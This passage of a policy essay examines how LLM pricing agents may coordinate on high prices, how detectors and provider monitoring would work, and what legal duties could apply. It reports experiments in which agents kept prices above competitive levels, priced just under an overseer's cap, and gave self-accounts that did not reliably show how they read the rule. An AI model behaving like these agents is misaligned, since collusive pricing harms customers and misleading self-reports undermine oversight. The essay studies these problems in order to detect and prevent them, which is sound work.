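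If the couriers agree to adopt the software only together, none of them can stay out and undercut the rest. If nobody adopts it, each earns $46,000, so the $9 version is now worth $12,000 to each courier, and the vendor can charge more for it. Prices should also rise with adoption, because fewer firms remain outside to undercut the group.

Harrington's formula for the average price without an agreement is:

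average price = (μ + bc) / (2b − d)

Here μ is the average strength of demand, c is the cost of serving a customer, b measures how much a firm's sales fall when it raises its own price, and d measures how much they rise when its rivals raise theirs. The formula does not include the adoption rate, so with the values from one of Harrington's charts (μ = 100, c = 10, b = 1 and d = 0.75), the average is 88 at every adoption rate. With an agreement, his equations give adopters an average of about 97 when a quarter of firms adopt, 113 when half do and 142 when three-quarters do.

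The test would be simple to apply to the couriers. Suppose there are many similar cities with 12 couriers each, and that three, six or nine of the couriers in each city use the software. The prices below are invented.

| Adoption rate | Adopters' average price, no agreement | Adopters' average price, agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | $8.00 | $8.10 |
| 50% | $8.00 | $8.35 |
| 75% | $8.00 | $8.75 |

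An economist would need to know which firms used the software, what they charged, and what else affected prices. The adoption rate also has to vary between cities or over time. Authorities and plaintiffs can get much of this information from the vendor and its customers through legal discovery. Sometimes public data are enough. Harrington notes that Assad and colleagues ran the test in their study of German petrol stations, using such data to infer when each station had adopted pricing software.

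The sample also has to include ordinary periods, because a few busy weeks before Christmas could make couriers with no agreement look as if they were colluding. In Harrington's model, the software charges more when demand is strong and less when it is weak, and these swings grow as more firms adopt it, even without an agreement. If an economist looked only at weeks when demand was 20% above average, the same chart values would give prices of about 100, 104 and 111 at the three adoption rates. *The Equilibrium Design of a Third-Party's Pricing Algorithm* (Harrington and Ortner, 2025) finds the same growing swings when firms are free to reject the software's recommendations.

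Differences between adopters can also distort the result. Harrington notes that if high-cost firms adopt first, average prices may look high when adoption is low, which could hide an agreement. But if couriers in expensive cities are keener to buy the software, prices will be higher where adoption is higher even if the software has no effect, which could be mistaken for an agreement.

Harrington acknowledges that the test may not hold in other models, and his own earlier work is a reason to take that seriously. In a 2020 draft, *Third Party Pricing Algorithms and the Intensity of Competition*, he found that a vendor's algorithm had an anticompetitive effect even when only one firm adopted it, and that the effect grew with adoption. A single adopter has nobody to agree with, so in that version a rising effect did not require an agreement among adopters.

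### Higher prices without an agreement

The test is weaker still when the couriers share a general model. Harrington's vendor chooses the average price its algorithm sets so that the product is worth buying. A foundation model provider sells the same model for thousands of uses, and how the model prices parcels may be an accident of training. The provider has no commercial reason to keep that price at the competitive level.

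Suppose the model tends to start with a high price and rarely responds to rivals' price cuts. When three of the 12 couriers in a city use it, the other nine undercut them, and the three agents eventually come down to $8.15. When six use it, there is less undercutting, and they settle at $8.35. When nine use it, only three rivals can take their customers, and the price stays at $8.65. Prices rise with adoption almost as they would under the agreement in the table, even though the couriers have never agreed on anything.

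Laboratory results suggest this can happen with some models, such as Gemini in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, but not all. An economist would therefore have to study the particular model before deciding what a rising price meant.

To do that, the provider could run the couriers' agents, with their real instructions, in a simulated market at each adoption rate. If simulated prices rose by 50 cents between 25% and 75% adoption and real prices did the same, no agreement would be needed to explain the increase. If real prices rose by 65 cents and simulated prices by only 20, the other 45 cents would need another explanation. That could be an agreement, or it could be anything the simulation left out, such as local costs or regular customers who never compare prices.

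Measuring adoption of the model and of the pricing application separately would also help. Suppose nine couriers in one city use the same model through three applications, while nine in another city all use it through one. If prices are equally high in both cities, the model is the more likely cause. If prices are high only where everyone uses the same application, investigators should turn to its developer.

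A provider could not do much of this alone. It knows how many of its direct customers seem to be couriers, but not how many couriers a city has or which of them use other models. It also lacks the final prices. A competition authority is better placed to run the test because it can collect records from every firm in the market. Even then, a positive result could show that the couriers' customers were paying more, but not that anyone had broken the law.

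### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a provider or an authority builds a detector and applies it to 5,000 markets, 50 of which are coordinated. The detector catches 80% of the coordinated markets and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Coordinated | Not coordinated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | about 248 | about 288 |
| Not flagged | 10 | about 4,702 | about 4,712 |
| Total | 50 | 4,950 | 5,000 |

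Only 40 of the 288 alarms, or about 14%, are correct. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are so many uncoordinated markets that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than true ones. The share of correct alarms depends heavily on how common coordination among agents is, which nobody knows. If only five of the 5,000 markets were coordinated, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

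A provider that received an alarm would know only that there was about a one-in-seven chance that its customers were running a cartel. That might justify a closer look but would be a poor reason to cut off four businesses.

The false alarms would also cluster in markets where honest behavior looks like collusion. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026) sets up a test for this in which a group of agents votes on a decision and some may be secretly colluding. The monitor cannot see the colluders' private channel or instructions. The honest groups include agents that coordinate privately for legitimate reasons, agents that refuse instructions to collude, and groups whose members are drawn to the same choice by openly known costs. The courier trade has equivalents of all three: agents that arrange to hand over parcels, an agent that rejects a rival's proposed price floor, and four firms that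 raise prices when fuel costs more.

The detector's designers also have to decide whether to flag every attempt at collusion or only successful collusion, a distinction that *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* draws. If one courier's agent proposes a $9 floor and the other three ignore it, a detector of successful collusion should not flag the proposal. A provider that wanted to intervene early would want it flagged, and so might the FTC, which can act against an invitation to collude that nobody accepts.

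A second check can make alarms much more reliable. If it had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would confirm 32 of the 40 real cases and only about 12 of the 248 false ones, so about 72% of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, the provider would then miss 18 of the 50 coordinated markets instead of ten.

However, checks that rely on similar evidence will not be independent. If four couriers' prices match because they share a model, their responses to events will probably match too, so one innocent cause will set off both detectors. If the second check wrongly confirmed half of the false alarms, only about 20% of the alarms that passed both checks would be right. The most useful second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as managers' emails about why they chose the software. An authority can demand those emails, but a model provider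 normally doesn't see them.

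## Whether providers should have to monitor and prevent coordination

None of the rules discussed so far clearly requires a model provider to look for coordination among its customers. According to DLA Piper, it is an open question in EU law whether providers must build guardrails against anticompetitive conduct like those many have built against hate speech. The main argument for such a duty comes from the economics of accidents. In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

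### The cheapest way to avoid the harm

The argument has three premises when applied to providers. A provider sees many deployments, while each courier sees only its own. The provider can change its model once for everyone. It also earns money from its customers' use, so it can fairly bear the cost. Suppose a provider spends $300,000 finding and correcting its model's tendency to price parcels too high, and the price per parcel falls by 20 cents in 100 cities like the one in the courier example. The couriers' customers would then save at least $1.6 million a month, which no single courier could achieve.

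The first premise is only partly true, because a provider rarely sees a whole market and a competition authority can see more of it. The provider's advantage is that it can study its own model.

The second premise is stronger. Fish and colleagues suggest that models might learn anticompetitive pricing from public documents about antitrust, including court cases and papers such as their own. Only the provider could correct that in training. But the model that prices parcels also plans budgets and bargains for buyers, so a correction for one trade could cause harm in another. If the provider told every courier's agent never to charge more than $8.20, it would also be giving rivals a common price limit, and in 1982 the U.S. Supreme Court held that competing doctors' agreements on maximum fees were illegal per se. Correcting how the model responds to rivals would be safer than giving it a price.

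The third premise is the weakest, because a provider that charges by usage gains nothing from an overcharge on parcels. Even a specialised vendor may not gain from one. Harrington and Ortner found that such a vendor would earn more by keeping the average price at the competitive level, even if it could get its clients to follow a higher one. However, Harrington (2025) writes in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a vendor may have an incentive to recommend prices above that level even without its clients' support or knowledge.

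The couriers choose the agents' goals and keep the gains. Each could probably lower its price by adding one sentence to its agent's instructions, so the courier is the cheapest avoider if only cost matters. But each has little reason to do so, because it earns $12,000 a month more at $9 than at $8. The provider has no such stake in the high price, which weakens the case for making it pay for the harm but is a good reason to trust it with the correction.

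A duty to monitor and prevent coordination would have to cover every major provider. Jo and colleagues' model suggests that firms may choose a less accurate model because it helps them coordinate. If only one provider corrected its model, couriers that liked the $9 price could switch to another provider. They could also download an open-weight model and undo the correction.

### Why a provider may prefer not to know

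A provider that monitors for coordination has to decide what to do if it finds any, and it may be worse off legally than if it had not looked.

In the United States, a conspirator must know of the conspiracy, and after *Cox* a provider is probably not liable for helping a cartel merely because it knows about it. A provider that doesn't monitor its customers' agents is therefore fairly safe, and monitoring them would give it no extra protection. Monitoring also adds some risk, because a plaintiff with other evidence that the provider joined the cartel could use the monitoring reports to prove that it knew.

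EU law gives a provider a stronger reason to act on what it finds, which also gives it a stronger reason not to look. Ignored complaints and internal documents about misuse can both count as signs that the provider knew. DLA Piper advises providers to assess whether their models could help firms collude, but the assessment could become evidence against a provider that then failed to act. The advice is good for a provider willing to fix what it finds, but one that expects the fix to be expensive may avoid the assessment.

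| What the provider does | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | Probably not liable | Probably not liable, unless it meant to help and accepted a foreseeable risk |
| Finds that its model tends to price high, and keeps the tendency | Possible FTC case if it kept the tendency because customers liked the margins | The finding may count as a sign of awareness |
| Finds a particular cartel and stops helping it | Little risk | Little risk |
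| Finds a particular cartel and carries on as before | Probably not liable for assistance alone, but its knowledge supports a hub claim | Greatest risk, although a court must still find an intention to contribute |

False alarms add to the problem. The detector in the earlier example raised about 288 alarms across 5,000 markets, and only 40 were correct. If each investigation cost $5,000, investigating them all would cost the provider $1.44 million. If it investigated none, it would hold written records of 40 real cartels it had ignored. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise the provider not to build the detector.

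A similar problem arose in US internet law in 1995, when a New York court treated Prodigy, an online service, as the publisher of a user's defamatory post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress removed this penalty the following year in section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. A comparable rule for collusion could provide that the results of a good-faith search do not by themselves prove that a provider joined a cartel or meant to help it.

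### Checking rivals' prices without becoming the hub

Even with that protection, monitoring could make a provider look more like a hub. The provider would have to compare four couriers' proposed prices, costs and spare capacity to find out whether their agents are coordinating. Its database would resemble the pool of hotel data alleged in the Atlantic City case. Cendyn allegedly used its pool to recommend prices, but a monitor would use its data only to flag suspected coordination.

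Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal (2026) model sellers whose algorithms can use information about one another's demand. Sharing this information raises total welfare when each seller designs its own algorithm, but lowers it and harms consumers more when a common supplier designs the algorithm for all of them. A provider that monitored competing sellers while selling them a pricing product would have both the information and the common algorithm, so it would need a reliable way to keep the information out of the algorithm.

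One option is a separate monitoring team with its own systems, which the people who train models, sell them or build pricing products could not access. This is fairly cheap, and banks and law firms use similar barriers. But outsiders would find it hard to check, and a single training run on the monitoring data could defeat the separation.

Aggregation is easier to check but removes the evidence of coordination. US health-care guidance once offered a "safety zone" for surveys in which hospitals shared prices or wages. According to Perkins Coie's *2026 guide reassessing algorithmic antitrust risk*, a third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and at least five hospitals had to contribute, none accounting for more than 25%. The results also could not reveal which hospital had supplied which data. The agencies withdrew the guidance in 2023. The four couriers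 would be too few to qualify. Even with a fifth, a three-month-old average would show that parcels cost $9, but not that one courier had raised its price five minutes after another's agent sent it a message.

An outside auditor working for a competition authority could compare the companies' separate logs without giving that detail to the provider's commercial staff. The CMA's older paper *Algorithms* notes that investigators can identify potentially problematic systems without access to the code or data, but need proper audit methods to establish whether a firm is breaking the law. An authority could therefore start with public prices and complaints and ask for private records later. However, the couriers might overcharge customers for months before an audit began.

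A provider can avoid the problem of pooling customer data by testing its model in simulated markets, which requires none. Such tests would not find a particular cartel, but they could show whether the model tends to keep prices high.

### The power to cut customers off

A duty to prevent coordination would also give providers a new reason to refuse service, and providers compete with some of their customers. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) describes what happened to Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic, which also sold its own coding agent, told Windsurf that it would end the start-up's access to some of those models within five days. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

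Windsurf's case did not involve collusion, and Anthropic also gave limited capacity as a reason. But if the law required providers to prevent coordination, a provider that sells a dispatch tool could cut off a customer that sells a competing one and cite an alarm, even though only about one alarm in seven is correct. The customer would struggle to prove another motive without the monitoring data, which the provider could refuse to disclose because it included rivals' prices.

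A customer that loses access to one provider can usually switch to another. Ramzanali and Rajan cite estimates that Anthropic received 40% of spending on access to models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. But if providers shared a list of suspected colluders and all refused to serve them, the providers could face a boycott claim themselves.

Ramzanali and Rajan propose a neutrality rule that would stop providers from unreasonably discriminating between similar customers in access, speed, price or quality. They would make exceptions for unlawful activity and for misuse that creates fraud or security risks. A provider could therefore cut off couriers for fixing prices, but the exception for unlawful activity would not cover Case 1, where the couriers only follow public prices. The provider could still correct the model for every customer, which would be neutral and would not require it to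 judge any of them.

### What happens when someone changes the agents

The value of a duty to prevent coordination also depends on whether prevention works. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested the simplest measure, which was to tell agents to avoid tacit collusion but not how to do so. The agents ran on GPT-5-mini in a two-seller market, with five runs for each condition. The table compares their prices with the competitive price of $1.47.

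| Sellers | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 57% above | 29% below |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 36% above | 28% below |
| Two patient, one without the rival's past prices | 42% above | 2% below |
| Two short-sighted agents | 29% below | 30% below |

The instruction eliminated the overcharge in all three markets that had one. But it seems to have gone too far, because two patient agents ended up charging about $1.04, barely above their cost of $1. At that price, by the market's demand formula, each firm would earn about a tenth of the profit it would make under ordinary competition. A courier whose agent behaved like this would soon rewrite the instruction or return to setting prices by hand. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* says that firms may have no incentive to add such an instruction, and that checking whether they have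 is currently impractical.

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared three measures using DeepSeek-V3.1 and the market and two prompt wordings from Fish and colleagues' study. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second reduced the profit shown to each agent:

reported profit = actual profit − (probability of detection × accumulated overcharge)

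The probability rose with the average price. The agents did not know the formula and saw only the lower profit. The third measure added another seller that set random prices around the old competitive level.

The results below are for the profit-focused wording, with seven runs per condition. Garra's index uses prices instead of profits, so it is not comparable with the collusion index used elsewhere. The 0.57 in the first row would be about 0.78 on the profit-based index if both firms charged the average price.

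| Measure | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price, of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 |
| Warning | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 |
| Expected damages | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 |
| Random entrant | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 |

The warning cut the index by more than half but left most runs above the competitive price. Expected damages worked better, although by the end they took less than 5% of the firms' profit on average. The random entrant had the largest effect, but a model provider cannot add a courier to a city. When the wording mentioned undercutting, the average price was below the competitive level even without any of these measures.

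Expected damages would be hard to use outside the laboratory. Garra could calculate the overcharge exactly because the competitive price followed from a known formula, but a provider would have to estimate the overcharge for every trade and city. The measure also works only if the agent sees the reduced profit, and a courier could give its agent the real figures instead.

A third experiment shows that models respond differently to oversight. In *Oversight is Not Compliance*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Anto and Vazquez tested three kinds of intervention in a two-seller market. An overseer logged the agents' prices, asked an agent once to revise its price, or vetoed the price. Vetoes brought Claude Sonnet 4's prices down to the competitive level, while requests for revision pushed DeepSeek-Chat V3's below it. GPT-5.4 mini's prices stayed above the competitive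 level under all three interventions.

The models also treated the overseer's price cap differently. Claude Sonnet 4 described the lower price in its notes as its own discovery about the market. DeepSeek-Chat V3 treated the cap as a target to overshoot, and GPT-5.4 mini priced just under it. GPT-5.4 mini's response suggests a risk in controlling agents with a common cap. If an overseer vetoed every parcel price above $8.50, four such agents might all settle at $8.49, even if competition would have produced $8.

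Anto and Vazquez also compared the agents' private notes, the reasons the agents gave publicly and a form on which the agents disclosed their own conduct. The form was the clearest, but none reliably showed how an agent understood the rule. An overseer therefore cannot use an agent's account of itself in place of price tests.

These experiments show that people can change agents' pricing, but they do not identify a correction that every provider could apply. They cover only a few models, with few runs, and a measure that worked on one model failed on another. Deployers can also undo a correction, sometimes without meaning to. A courier that tells its agent not to undermine profitability may only want to cover its own fuel costs, but similar wording produced the higher prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments.

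### Testing before release

A pre-release test has to define what counts as failure. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that high prices alone do not show collusion, because collusion depends on how the agents would react to one another. To test for it, a researcher has to make one agent undercut a rival and see whether the rival responds with price cuts that make undercutting unprofitable.

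That test suits a court deciding whether agents colluded, but it is less suitable for protecting customers. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Gemini agents rarely responded when a rival undercut them, yet prices stayed high. A model like that could pass a test for punishment and still leave parcel customers paying $9. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* concentrates on prices because high prices hurt consumers whatever process produces them. A provider should measure both punishment and prices, and a safety rule should give more weight to prices.

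Providers cannot rely on reading the agents' reasoning alone, because an agent can describe its decisions accurately and still overcharge. Lee and Park found that in markets with three sellers, GPT-5's stated reasoning matched its behaviour more closely than the other models' did, but its prices stayed above the competitive level.

### Who would act, and on what proof

The table applies six possible policies to Case 1, where the agents use only public prices, and Case 3, where the provider sells a product that pools the couriers' data.

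| Policy | Who acts | What someone has to show | Case 1 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour for monitoring | Provider | Its search was reasonable | Provider gains protection, but the price may stay at $9 | No protection for the pool the provider built |
| Duty to act on notice | Whoever complains, then the provider | Specific evidence of an agreement | Nothing to act on | Adds little, because the provider already knows about the pool |
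| Pre-release testing | Provider | The model's prices in simulated markets | Provider corrects a high-pricing default | Misses the problem unless the test includes the pricing product |
| Certification of pricing agents | Developer or deployer, and a certifier | The finished agent passes a standard test | Catches some high-pricing agents | Certifier can reject the live data pool |
| Remedy aimed at the algorithm | Court or authority | The algorithm raises prices and a workable change would help | An order could change the default | An order could remove the live data |
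| Liability for deployers alone | Authority or customers | An agreement among the couriers | Nobody is liable | Couriers are liable if they agreed, but the provider is not |

A safe harbour would solve much of the knowledge problem, but it would not require providers to monitor. Its value also depends on what counts as reasonable effort. A provider should not gain protection if it searched only for the words "price fixing", which would find very little, or if it found four agents agreeing on a price floor and did nothing.

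A duty to act on notice would work best in Case 2. If a parcel customer sent the provider logs in which the agents settled on $9, the provider would not have to search for anything. But competitors could use false notices to disrupt one another, and a provider might receive too many to check, as Cox did with complaints about music sharing. A useful notice would therefore name the firms and the market and include the messages or other evidence. The provider could first stop the agents from discussing public prices and require a manager to approve price changes, which would do much less damage than cutting off a business by mistake. If the evidence were strong, the provider should tell the competition authority before telling the couriers, so that the couriers could not delete their logs.

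Certification covers the model together with its instructions and data, which is an advantage over testing the model alone. But the price also depends on which agents interact. Five models and ten sets of instructions make 50 possible agents, and if four couriers each use one, there are 292,825 possible combinations. A certifier could test only a small sample of these, and a courier could change its instructions the next day. Certification makes more sense for a pricing product that many firms use unchanged than for agents that each firm builds itself.

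Some legal scholars would aim the remedy at the algorithm. Harrington and Samuel Weinstein have proposed such a remedy for harm that a vendor causes without its clients' request, approval or knowledge. *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, a July 2026 article, argues that such remedies answer two old objections to treating tacit coordination as illegal. Technical tests can show how an algorithm responds to rivals, which is hard to prove about a human manager. A court can also order firms to avoid a particular kind of algorithm without setting their prices or hiding public prices. MacKay and Weinstein argued in 2022 for regulating when and how firms set prices, because pricing algorithms can harm consumers even without collusion.

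This approach suits Case 3 better than Case 1. A court can order a company to remove live data from a pricing product, as the RealPage settlement largely does. A general model has no separate pricing formula for the court to change, so the order would have to describe a result in simulated markets and leave the provider to work out how to achieve it. The provider could easily overshoot, as the GPT-5-mini results show.

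Harrington objects that some proposed remedies do not properly account for the benefits of shared software and may not prevent the harm. To weigh those benefits in the courier example, suppose pooled data saves each of the four firms $2,000 a month, $8,000 in total, but raises the price from $8 to $9. The 16,000 parcels that go unsent would have been worth $40,000 more to their senders than they cost to carry. Removing the pool would then be worthwhile, even without counting the $80,000 that customers overpay. It might not be worthwhile if the pool raised the price by only a few cents.

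Holding only deployers liable is fair in that the couriers choose the goals and keep the money. Authorities can already pursue deployers, as the Justice Department did with the property manager Willow Bridge. But a rule that exempted suppliers would protect the company that built the pool in Case 3, which existing law holds liable if it joined the couriers' agreement.

The case for making providers monitor all their customers is weak, because they would see only parts of most markets, raise many false alarms and collect the same data that makes a hub suspect. A narrower duty is easier to defend. It would require large providers to test their models in a few standard markets before release, correct defaults that keep prices high, and respond to specific evidence of an agreement. A safe harbour would protect the test results of a provider that acted on them. A company that sold a pricing product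 would have to test the whole product, including any pooled data.

This would not guarantee an $8 parcel price in Case 1, because the couriers could still tell their agents to follow one another's public prices. Current antitrust law would allow that.
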